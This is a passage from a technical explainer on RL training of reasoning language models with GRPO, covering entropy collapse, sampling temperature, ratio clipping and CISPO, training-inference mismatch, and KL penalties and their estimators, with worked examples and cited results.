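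*DeepSeek-V3.2* repairs the mismatch with Keep Sampling Mask. The sampler records which tokens survived truncation at each position, and the trainer applies the same mask when it computes the new probabilities. Both distributions then cover the same two tokens, and the ratio starts at 1. DeepSeek found that top-p with this mask kept the policy's language consistent during training. The mask doesn't restore the exploration lost to truncation, because a removed token can't earn a reward at that position and its logit gets no direct gradient there.

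### Why entropy falls during training

Temperature is a setting of the sampler, and the trainer can change it at any time without altering the model. Entropy is a property of the policy itself. For one position it is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

which is about 0.36 nats for probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Sampling at 0.7 draws from a distribution with an entropy of 0.17, and sampling at 1.2 from one with 0.47, but the policy stays as it was. Researchers usually average entropy over all the positions in a set of responses.

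Training changes the policy's entropy. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. If an update raises the first to 95% and shrinks the other two in proportion, entropy falls from 0.36 to 0.21. If the update adds the five percentage points to the 9% token instead, entropy rises to 0.46. Updates therefore make the policy more predictable when they reinforce a common choice and less predictable when they reinforce a rare one. Most correct rollouts follow paths that the policy already favours, so updates that reinforce common choices tend to dominate. Researchers call it entropy collapse when entropy drops close to zero early in training.

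Raising the temperature does little to restore variety that has already collapsed. Once a token's probability has fallen to 0.01%, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 raises it only to about 0.05%.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a formula. For an idealised update called the natural policy gradient, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

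$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),A(a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$ and $A(a)$ is its advantage. The covariance is positive when likelier tokens tend to have higher advantages, and entropy then falls. The derivation treats every logit in every context as separately adjustable, which isn't true of a neural network. When Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, however, its entropy followed the covariance closely. The covariance stayed positive throughout the run and was larger on easier prompts, where the policy's favoured answers were more often right.

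Later tests of the prediction gave mixed results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared it with 44 changes in entropy between successive checkpoints from 11 runs that hadn't failed. The predicted direction was right for 42 of them, and the median error in size was 12.7%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports changes in entropy that contradict the prediction and attributes them to an interaction with clipping. Both findings can be correct, because the formula describes the effect of the reward and clipping can alter the result. Cui and colleagues had tested the formula without clipping.

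### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues also found a simple relation between entropy and accuracy. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, and fitted

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems, $H$ is the policy's average entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and dataset. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.5$, for instance, accuracy would be 33.5% at an entropy of 0.5 and could never exceed $b-a$, or 40%, which it would reach when entropy ran out.

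On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted final accuracy with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. Replacing GRPO with either of two other algorithms did not change the curve. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains reward by losing entropy, and that performance stops improving once no entropy is left.

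The close fit doesn't establish that entropy loss limits accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, as they would if the policy had simply learned most of what it could from the training problems. Cui and colleagues also don't regard the relation as universal, since other researchers have observed different patterns with other models and with off-policy data.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives a more general law from a model in which training shifts probability between whole solution strategies. The exponential becomes $e^{H/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best one, and the formula from Cui and colleagues is the case $\kappa=1$. Entropy in this model can also rise before it falls, when the best strategies start out underused. But $H$ here is the entropy over strategies, whereas Cui and colleagues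 measured entropy over tokens. A policy could vary its wording widely while always using the same strategy, so the derivation explains the fitted curve only if the two entropies rise and fall together.

A more direct test is to maintain entropy and see whether accuracy still improves. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where it rose sharply and then stalled. The ceiling in the fitted curve is therefore best read as a prediction for runs that do nothing to preserve entropy. Cui and colleagues likewise say it isn't an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

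Entropy is also a poor guide to accuracy across tasks. Under the fitted relation, accuracy rises as entropy falls, but Jin and colleagues found a strong negative correlation only on a programming benchmark (−0.89). The correlation for average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024 and 0.09 on MATH-500. For pass@64, it was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks, reaching 0.59 on one, which makes sense because variety helps most when a model has many attempts.

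Collapse also makes the model's confidence less informative about whether an answer is right. After GRPO, the model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and incorrect responses, and the gap between them narrowed. The effect was worse in runs where Jin and colleagues deliberately lowered entropy.

### Entropy bonuses and more selective remedies

The traditional remedy in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, which adds $\alpha H$ to the objective to reward the policy for staying uncertain. The coefficient $\alpha$ is hard to set for language models. Cui and colleagues found that values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than the baselines'.

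Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, attribute the weak results of such bonuses to the very large number of possible responses. The bonus rewards all uncertainty equally. This may help where a proof could go two ways, but in the middle of a number or a word nearly every alternative token is wrong, and the bonus makes those tokens more likely too.

One response is to adjust the coefficient during training. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found that the right value also varied with the training data, so they set a target entropy of 0.2. The coefficient grows by 0.005 at each step where entropy is below the target and shrinks by the same amount when it is above, and the bonus applies only below the target. Their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model kept improving with this control. Because the trainer must still choose a target, Liu, Diao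 and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, preferred a raised upper clip limit with a small KL penalty.

Another approach targets particular tokens. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words that set the direction of an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to have higher entropy. Its method adds a limited entropy term to the advantage, which gives uncertain tokens extra weight without directly pushing the policy to become more uncertain.

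Cui and colleagues target the tokens that cause the fall in entropy. At the start of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

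| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

A few outlying tokens may not be the only cause of entropy collapse. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the most extreme tokens accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance in failed responses but only 5% to 18% in successful ones, where it was spread over many tokens. Jin and colleagues find that tokens with positive advantages, which come from successful responses, are the main cause of collapse. If so, restraining a few outliers leaves much of the downward pressure on entropy in place. *What Broke & Why* likewise reports that Clip-Cov slowed collapse but didn't prevent it in every run. In one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy only fluctuated, so high entropy isn't sufficient for learning.

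Varied training material also helps. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell further when they trained on fewer or more similar problems. Lu and colleagues varied the instructions instead, mixing 13 prompt templates in one run. Some of the templates instruct the model to check its work or to reason in a set format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 45.2 over five benchmarks, compared with 42.6 for GRPO with a single template. The 45.2 came from a selected checkpoint, and another checkpoint averaged 44.1.

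### Comparisons of training temperature

If low entropy hampers learning, a higher sampling temperature during training should help, at least until too many samples contain errors. Few controlled experiments test this, and even fewer report final scores. The clearest experiment is in *T1* (2025), which trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at four temperatures with top-p fixed at 0.95.

| Training temperature | MATH-500 | AIME | Omni-MATH-500 |
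|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78.2 | 19.1 | 32.0 |
| 1.1 | 84.6 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| 1.2 | 86.4 | 29.3 | 38.6 |
| 1.3 | 84.6 | 24.3 | 36.4 |

The model scored 77.2 on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. Training at a temperature of 0.9 raised that score by only one point, while training at 1.2 raised it by nine. Runs at 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. The suggested explanation is that a policy sampling at low temperature can't easily recover once it starts repeating itself, because it rarely produces a coherent response to learn from. Min-p, a different form of truncation that removes tokens far less likely than the top one, cut the AIME score at 1.2 from 29.3 to 11.5. The recipe also included an entropy bonus and penalties for repetitive or garbled text, which may be why training worked at such high temperatures.

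In two other comparisons, 0.6 was also too low. He and colleagues trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model at 0.6 and at 1.0, with groups of 16 and the same entropy target. The run at 0.6 started with lower entropy and learned more slowly. *Scaling Up RL* compared 0.6 with 1.2 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Early in training, the run at 0.6 had higher rewards at first, but its reward and AIME accuracy then fell, while the run at 1.2 improved steadily. The higher temperature also did better late in training, when one might expect a strong policy to need less exploration. Liu, Diao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the model.

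*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of programming models, also found that training at a temperature of 0.6 could fail, but a Qwen-3 model remained stable at 1.8, far above the point where scores in *T1* began to fall. The best results came from starting at a low temperature and raising it later, because the models tolerated higher temperatures as training went on. DeepSeek instead lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in its second stage, although that stage also introduced general prompts and reward models.

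*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that adjusts the temperature during training. The method calculates how likely each rollout would have been at several candidate temperatures, then favours the temperatures that make successful rollouts likely and unsuccessful ones unlikely. This requires no extra samples. Used with GRPO, the method outperformed fixed temperatures on five mathematics benchmarks. However, it relies on successes the policy has already found, so it may not pick the temperature most likely to uncover new ones.

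These settings all apply to training. The temperature for testing the finished model is chosen separately. Cui and colleagues, for example, trained at 1 but tested at 0.6 on some benchmarks and always took the most likely token on the others. The comparison by He and colleagues is fair because they tested both policies at 0.6. If they had tested each policy at its own training temperature, the scores would have reflected differences in sampling as well as in what the policies had learned.

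The test temperature may matter less after training. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) sampled 64 answers per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Before GRPO, higher temperatures lowered the success rate on easy problems and slightly raised it on hard ones. After GRPO, the differences had largely disappeared. The trained model was therefore more dependable, but a higher temperature no longer gave it a small advantage on hard problems.

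## Clipping and the size of each update

Group size and temperature determine which responses are available for training. Clipping is meant to limit how far the policy moves on those responses before the trainer samples new ones.

### The probability ratio

For each token in a rollout, the probability ratio $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. A token whose probability has risen from 10% to 12% has a ratio of 1.2. Immediately after sampling, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1.

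Ratios move away from 1 because trainers update the policy several times on each set of samples. For DeepSeek-R1, they made 16 updates per set. This saves generation time, but the samples represent the current policy less well with each update.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced clipping in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to make this reuse safe. They tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training without a limit averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. Clip ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 averaged 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. The original evidence for the usual default of 0.2 therefore comes from small networks that control simulated robots, a very different task from writing text.

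### What clipping does to the gradient

For a single token, the clipped part of the GRPO objective is $\min(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A)$. The table gives its value for a clip range $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 and advantages of 1 and −1.

| Ratio | Advantage of 1 | Advantage of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7, gradient pushes up | −0.8, no gradient |
| 1.0 | 1.0, gradient pushes up | −1.0, gradient pushes down |
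| 1.3 | 1.2, no gradient | −1.3, gradient pushes down |

With a positive advantage, the value rises with the ratio until 1.2 and then stays flat, so a token past that point stops contributing to the update. With a negative advantage, the value is flat when the ratio is below 0.8. The gradient remains in the other two corners of the table, so the update still raises the probability of a token from a good rollout that has become less likely and lowers that of a token from a bad rollout that has become more likely.

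Clipping removes a token's gradient but does not cap its ratio. Whether the gradient is removed depends on the ratio before the step, so one large step can carry a ratio from 1.0 to 1.5, and the clipped term then does nothing to pull it back to the limit of 1.2. All tokens also share the model's parameters. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) explains that similar gradients from other samples can push a ratio further out after its own gradient has vanished, as can the optimiser's momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) found that the largest ratios during PPO training consistently exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small.

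Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training on random rewards, points out that a trainer can therefore enable clipping without it ever taking effect. This happened in the original *DeepSeekMath* run, which made only one update per round of sampling. Its learning rate and KL penalty limited how far the policy moved.

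### Rare tokens and common tokens

The limit is a multiple of the old probability, so it allows rare tokens a much smaller absolute increase than common ones. With a range of 0.2, clipping stops the upward push on a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. A token at 90% would have a limit of 108%, so clipping never stops its rise. If each round of sampling raised the rare token exactly to its limit, it would take 22 rounds to go from 1% to above 50%, since $0.01\times1.2^{22}\approx0.55$.

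| Upper limit on the ratio | Where a token at 1% stops | Rounds from 1% to 50% | Old probability above which the limit can't bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2% | 22 | 83% |
| 1.28 | 1.28% | 16 | 78% |
| 11 | 11% | 2 | 9% |

*DAPO* (2025) identifies this asymmetry as a cause of entropy collapse. In its runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%. Its remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.8, because loosening the lower limit could push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. With this change, entropy stayed higher and a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score rose from 36 to 38. Clip-Higher was one of several techniques added in sequence, which together raised the score from 30 to 50, so its gain might have been different in another order. *What Broke & Why* found that Clip-Higher delayed entropy collapse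 but did not prevent it.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed the two limits, separately and together, for tokens with a probability below 10% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Without the upper limit, entropy stayed high but learning was hardly faster. Without the lower limit, learning was much faster until entropy collapsed. Removing both worked best. These results support DAPO's account of entropy but suggest that the upper limit alone wasn't what slowed learning.

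Qi and colleagues argue that an update should be stopped when the absolute change in probability is too large, rather than when the ratio of new to old probability is outside a set range. A token that goes from 0.01% to 1% has a ratio of 100 but gains only about one percentage point. A token that falls from 99% to 80% has a ratio of 0.81, inside the usual range, although 19 points have moved to other tokens. Limiting the absolute change led to faster and more stable learning than GRPO with Clip-Higher in five mathematics set-ups with models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters.

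DeepSeek-R1 uses a clipping range of 10, much larger than 0.2, as a compromise between lost gradients and instability. This puts the lower limit at $1-10=-9$. The ratio can't be negative, so clipping never limits updates that make an unsuccessful response less likely.

How loose the upper limit is depends on what the ratio covers. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole response, so its ratio is the product of the ratios of all the tokens. In a response of 1,000 tokens, an average increase of 0.24% per token gives a ratio of 11. If DeepSeek applied the formula as printed, the range would tightly limit the overall change in a long response but still let a few tokens change a great deal.

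### Clipped importance weights

Even a raised limit discards the gradient of every token beyond it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that this was especially harmful when training a base model to reason. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a change of direction, were rare in the base model's output. Their ratios rose sharply after the first update, so clipping excluded them from the remaining updates on the same samples. Clip-Higher helped less than MiniMax wanted, because each batch was used for 16 rounds of updates.

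MiniMax's method, CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation), limits the weight on a token's gradient and keeps the gradient itself. In GRPO, an unclipped token contributes

$$\rho\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

to the update, where the last factor is the direction that makes the token more likely. CISPO replaces $\rho$ with $\min(\rho,c)$ and treats this weight as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Suppose the cap $c$ is 5 and a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 8. Its weight is 5 under CISPO, 8 without any cap, and zero under GRPO with a range of 0.2. The cap biases the gradient slightly but prevents a few extreme ratios from dominating it.

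In MiniMax's test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many training steps. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used CISPO to train a trillion-parameter base model. They capped the weight at 5 and set no lower bound, because they wanted to amplify reasoning tokens that had very low probabilities under the base model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a similar objective for MiniMax's later models.

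Even with the cap, every update raises the probability of a token with a positive advantage, however far it has already risen. Tang and colleagues compared the methods on a 104-billion-parameter model and found that CISPO was both the fastest and the least stable, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. Entropy collapsed and the reward crashed without a KL penalty, but training stayed stable with a small one. Qi and colleagues also saw CISPO collapse on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, even though the training set contained only problems that the starting model could solve. CISPO therefore seems to speed up early learning, but it needs some other restraint on the policy.

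### Stale samples and mismatched software

In practice, the ratio can differ from 1 even if the policy hasn't changed since sampling. Trainers usually generate rollouts with an inference engine, software built for fast text generation, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. The two engines can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, because they round numbers and order their calculations differently.

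Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{infer}}^{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{update ratio}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{infer}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}$$

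If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities with the training engine, clipping acts only on the update ratio. An update ratio of 1.15 is inside the usual range, but if the mismatch ratio is 1.3, the ratio of the current probability to the sampling probability is about 1.5.

The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts a token goes to, and the effect spreads through all later layers. The mismatch also affects rare tokens more. If the training engine gives a token odds 1.5 times as high as the inference engine does, the mismatch ratio is about 1.5 for a token at 1% but only 1.05 for one at 90%.

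Differences between the probabilities computed by the training and inference engines can ruin a run by themselves. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes an inference engine that reproduces the training engine's probabilities exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with this engine and with a standard one, making one update per batch so no samples were stale. Accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at about 29% and then fell to 7% with the standard engine, but reached 53% with the exact one.

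The same researchers then tested GRPO with ordinary clipping on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training reward stayed around 0.93 with the exact engine. With the standard engine and recomputed old probabilities, it eventually collapsed to nearly zero. Using the inference engine's own probabilities in the denominator avoided total collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The ratio then measures the full distance from the sampling distribution, but the gradient still comes from the training engine. In a separate check on the first ten steps of training, 17.3% of tokens moved in the direction opposite to that implied by their advantage, compared with none under the exact engine.

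Tang and colleagues had more success with the inference engine's probabilities in the denominator. Their baseline collapsed within about 800 steps, while the corrected run remained stable. They also used a KL penalty and computed the most sensitive parts of the model at higher numerical precision, which reduces the mismatch at its source. MiniMax had likewise found that the reward didn't grow until it computed the M1 model's output layer at higher precision. For mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek records which experts processed each token during sampling and uses the same ones in training.

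A trainer can also multiply each token's gradient by the mismatch ratio, but a few very large ratios then make the update very noisy. A fixed cap on the ratio reduces the noise but puts rare tokens at a disadvantage, much as ordinary clipping does. Yu and colleagues instead cap the difference in odds, which gives a looser limit to rare tokens and a tighter one to common tokens. Their method had the highest average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

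### Masking negative samples that have drifted too far

*DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a check on whole responses, called off-policy sequence masking. The trainer drops a response's reward term from the update if its advantage is negative and

$$-\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\ln\rho_{i,t}>\delta.$$

The left side is the average fall in the log-probability of the response's tokens, and $\delta$ is a threshold that the trainer sets. The old probabilities in these ratios come directly from the inference engine, so the average includes both the policy's movement and the software mismatch.

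Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1 and every token in an unsuccessful response has fallen to 89% of its old probability. No ratio has reached the lower clip limit of 0.8, so ordinary clipping leaves every gradient in place. The average fall in log probability is $-\ln 0.89$, or about 0.117, which exceeds $\delta$, so the mask removes the response. By then, the policy would be about $10^{50}$ times less likely to write a 1,000-token response, because the small reductions multiply across tokens.

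The mask applies only to unsuccessful responses. DeepSeek reasons that a model benefits most from learning from its own mistakes, while mistakes it would no longer make can distort the update. The company observed that some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable were more stable with the mask.

An experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the focus on negative samples, though at the level of single tokens. They took an unstable method with no clipping and blocked only the updates on negative samples where a token's probability had already fallen by at least 50 percentage points. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them stabilised training. A threshold of 80 points let through enough harmful updates for the run to collapse.

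### One round and many rounds

Clipping measures change from the policy that produced the latest samples, and that policy changes every round. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 updates, at 16 per round, amount to 650 rounds of sampling. With a clip range of 0.2, a token's probability could still rise from one in a million to 50% in 72 rounds if the token kept appearing in successful rollouts. A run can therefore stay within the clip range throughout and still end far from its starting model. The KL penalty measures distance from a reference model that stays fixed for many rounds, 25 at a time in DeepSeek-R1, so it can restrain changes that accumulate across rounds.

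## The KL penalty and distance from the reference model

The GRPO objective subtracts $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from a reference model. How strongly this penalty constrains the policy depends on how many nats of divergence an improvement requires and how much reward the penalty subtracts per nat.

### Measuring distance in nats

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the reference model is

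$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where the sum covers every possible response $y$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a policy abandons half of the reference model's probability and doubles the rest, every response it still produces is twice as likely as before, and the divergence is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. Divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.005 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens.

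Best-of-$n$ sampling gives a feel for these sizes. Suppose we draw 16 responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest score. If no two responses tie, one that scores better than a fraction $u$ of all responses becomes $16u^{15}$ times as likely as in a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the kept responses gives

$$\ln 16-\tfrac{15}{16}\approx 1.84 \text{ nats}.$$

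Choosing the best of $n$ samples gives a distribution with a KL divergence of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ from the reference model, so even the best of 512 is only 5.2 nats away. Tied rewards reduce this distance. With a 0/1 reward and a success rate of 1%, taking the best of 16 raises success to 14.9% at a distance of just 0.27 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The formula above, called reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses. If the policy stops producing responses that made up 10% of the reference model's output and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, reverse KL is 0.11 nats, while forward KL is infinite.

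### The optimum of the penalised objective

Suppose the policy could be any distribution over responses. For one prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL. Writing the reward as $\beta\ln e^{R(y)/\beta}$ lets us combine the two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}=-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\ln Z,$$

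$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. It doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. The optimum is the reference distribution with each response reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

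With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the probability of each correct response grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to that of each incorrect one. The odds of success (the probability of success divided by that of failure) therefore grow by the same factor.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Success rate, starting from 1% | Success rate, starting from one in a million |
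|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60.0% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | $7.2\times10^{10}$ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | about $10^{434}$ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last two rows use the coefficients from *DeepSeekMath* and DeepSeek-R1. At these values, the optimal policy succeeds almost every time, even on a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts.

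If the reference model has a 1% success rate on a prompt, and training moves all the probability to correct responses while keeping their relative proportions, each correct response becomes 100 times as likely. The KL divergence from the reference model is then $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats. At $\beta=0.04$ the penalty is 0.18, while the expected reward rises by 0.99. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that no other distribution with perfect success is closer to the original. A policy that instead settled on a single correct response with an initial probability of 0.01% would move 9.2 nats, for a penalty of 0.37. The penalty is smaller for a policy that keeps several correct responses, but even the narrow policy gains much more reward than it loses to the penalty.

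*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a KL penalty on the full distribution keeps the success rate below 100% whenever the reference model is imperfect. In one example with $\beta=0.04$, the failure rate is about one in 700 million.

Finite sampling limits the policy long before the KL penalty does. The penalty holds the optimal success rate down to 50% only if the starting rate is about $e^{-1/\beta}$, or one in 72 billion at $\beta=0.04$. A run with as many rollouts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, about 5.3 million, would have roughly a 1 in 14,000 chance of sampling such a success even once.

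### Where GRPO departs from the formula

The calculation assumes raw rewards, a fixed reference model and exact optimisation. GRPO doesn't meet any of these assumptions in full.

Dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation enlarges the reward signal but doesn't change the KL penalty, so the penalty becomes relatively weaker. In large groups with a success rate of 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a KL coefficient of 0.04 acts like 0.004 would without the division. Dividing by response length doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty, because it scales both equally.

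Small groups can keep the policy closer to the reference model. At a success rate of 1%, every sample gets the same reward in most groups of 16. Those groups contribute only the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back if it has already moved away from the reference model. The optimum is where unlimited training would end, and a real run may stop far short of it on prompts that seldom produce a success.

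The formula also assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately. But in a neural network, all responses share parameters, so an update can move the policy on prompts where there was nothing to gain. Finally, the penalty's gradient may not be the gradient of the KL divergence.

### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate the divergence from the tokens that the policy sampled. Let $r$ be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Three estimators are in common use:

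$$k_1=-\ln r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\ln r.$$

The average of $k_1$ is exactly the reverse KL, but individual values can be negative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that the high variance of $k_1$ can make even the estimate for a whole sample negative. The average of $k_2$ differs slightly from the reverse KL. GRPO uses $k_3$, which has the same average as $k_1$ and is never negative.

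An accurate estimate of the KL divergence doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. Changing the policy's parameters changes the KL divergence by changing both each token's log ratio and how often the policy samples that token. If the trainer adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, as GRPO does, the gradient misses the change in frequency because the samples are already fixed. If the trainer instead subtracts the estimate from the reward without differentiating it, the gradient captures only the change in frequency.

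Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B 50% each, and the policy gives them 80% and 20%. For A, $k_1$ is 0.470 and $k_3$ is 0.095. For B, they are −0.916 and 0.584. The table shows the average value of each estimator and its gradient with respect to A's logit. A positive gradient means the penalty pushes A's probability back towards 50%.

| Estimator and placement | Average value | Gradient |
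|---|---|---|
| True reverse KL | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0.193 | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.193 | 0.300 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.193 | −0.078 |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, so it only adds noise. With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model, because it penalises B, the token that has already become rarer, more heavily. $k_2$ is the only one of the three that gives a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient is correct when it is used in the loss.

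Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models on the MATH problems, trying both $k_1$ and $k_3$ in the reward and in the loss. Their results match the arithmetic. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss. It was often unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, and it collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient with $k_3$ in the reward.

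GRPO uses $k_3$ in the loss, which is stable because its average gradient is that of forward KL at each token. It still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but with a different strength from reverse KL. This can matter at the optimum. With $\beta=0.04$ and a starting success rate of 1%, the optimal policy under a forward-KL penalty over whole responses would fail about 4% of the time, compared with one time in 700 million under reverse KL.

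Shah and colleagues found that putting $k_1$ in the reward produced better models than putting $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta=0.05$, the relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside its training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 16% and 4%. These runs used a simpler leave-one-out baseline instead of GRPO's advantage.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the gradient and keeps $k_3$ in the loss. It multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling:

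$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left(r-1-\ln r\right).$$

Immediately after sampling, the ratio is 1, so the value doesn't change. The ratio still has a gradient, which supplies the missing effect of sampling frequency. In the example, it adds −0.078 to 0.300, giving the correct 0.222.

The correction matters most for tokens that have become much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. Suppose a token has a probability of 10% under the reference model and 0.01% under the policy, so $r$ is 1,000. If the policy samples it, the original $k_3$ pushes its log probability up with a weight of $r-1$, or 999. The corrected weight is $\ln r$, about 6.9. DeepSeek reports that the large weights produced noisy updates, which degraded later samples and destabilised training.

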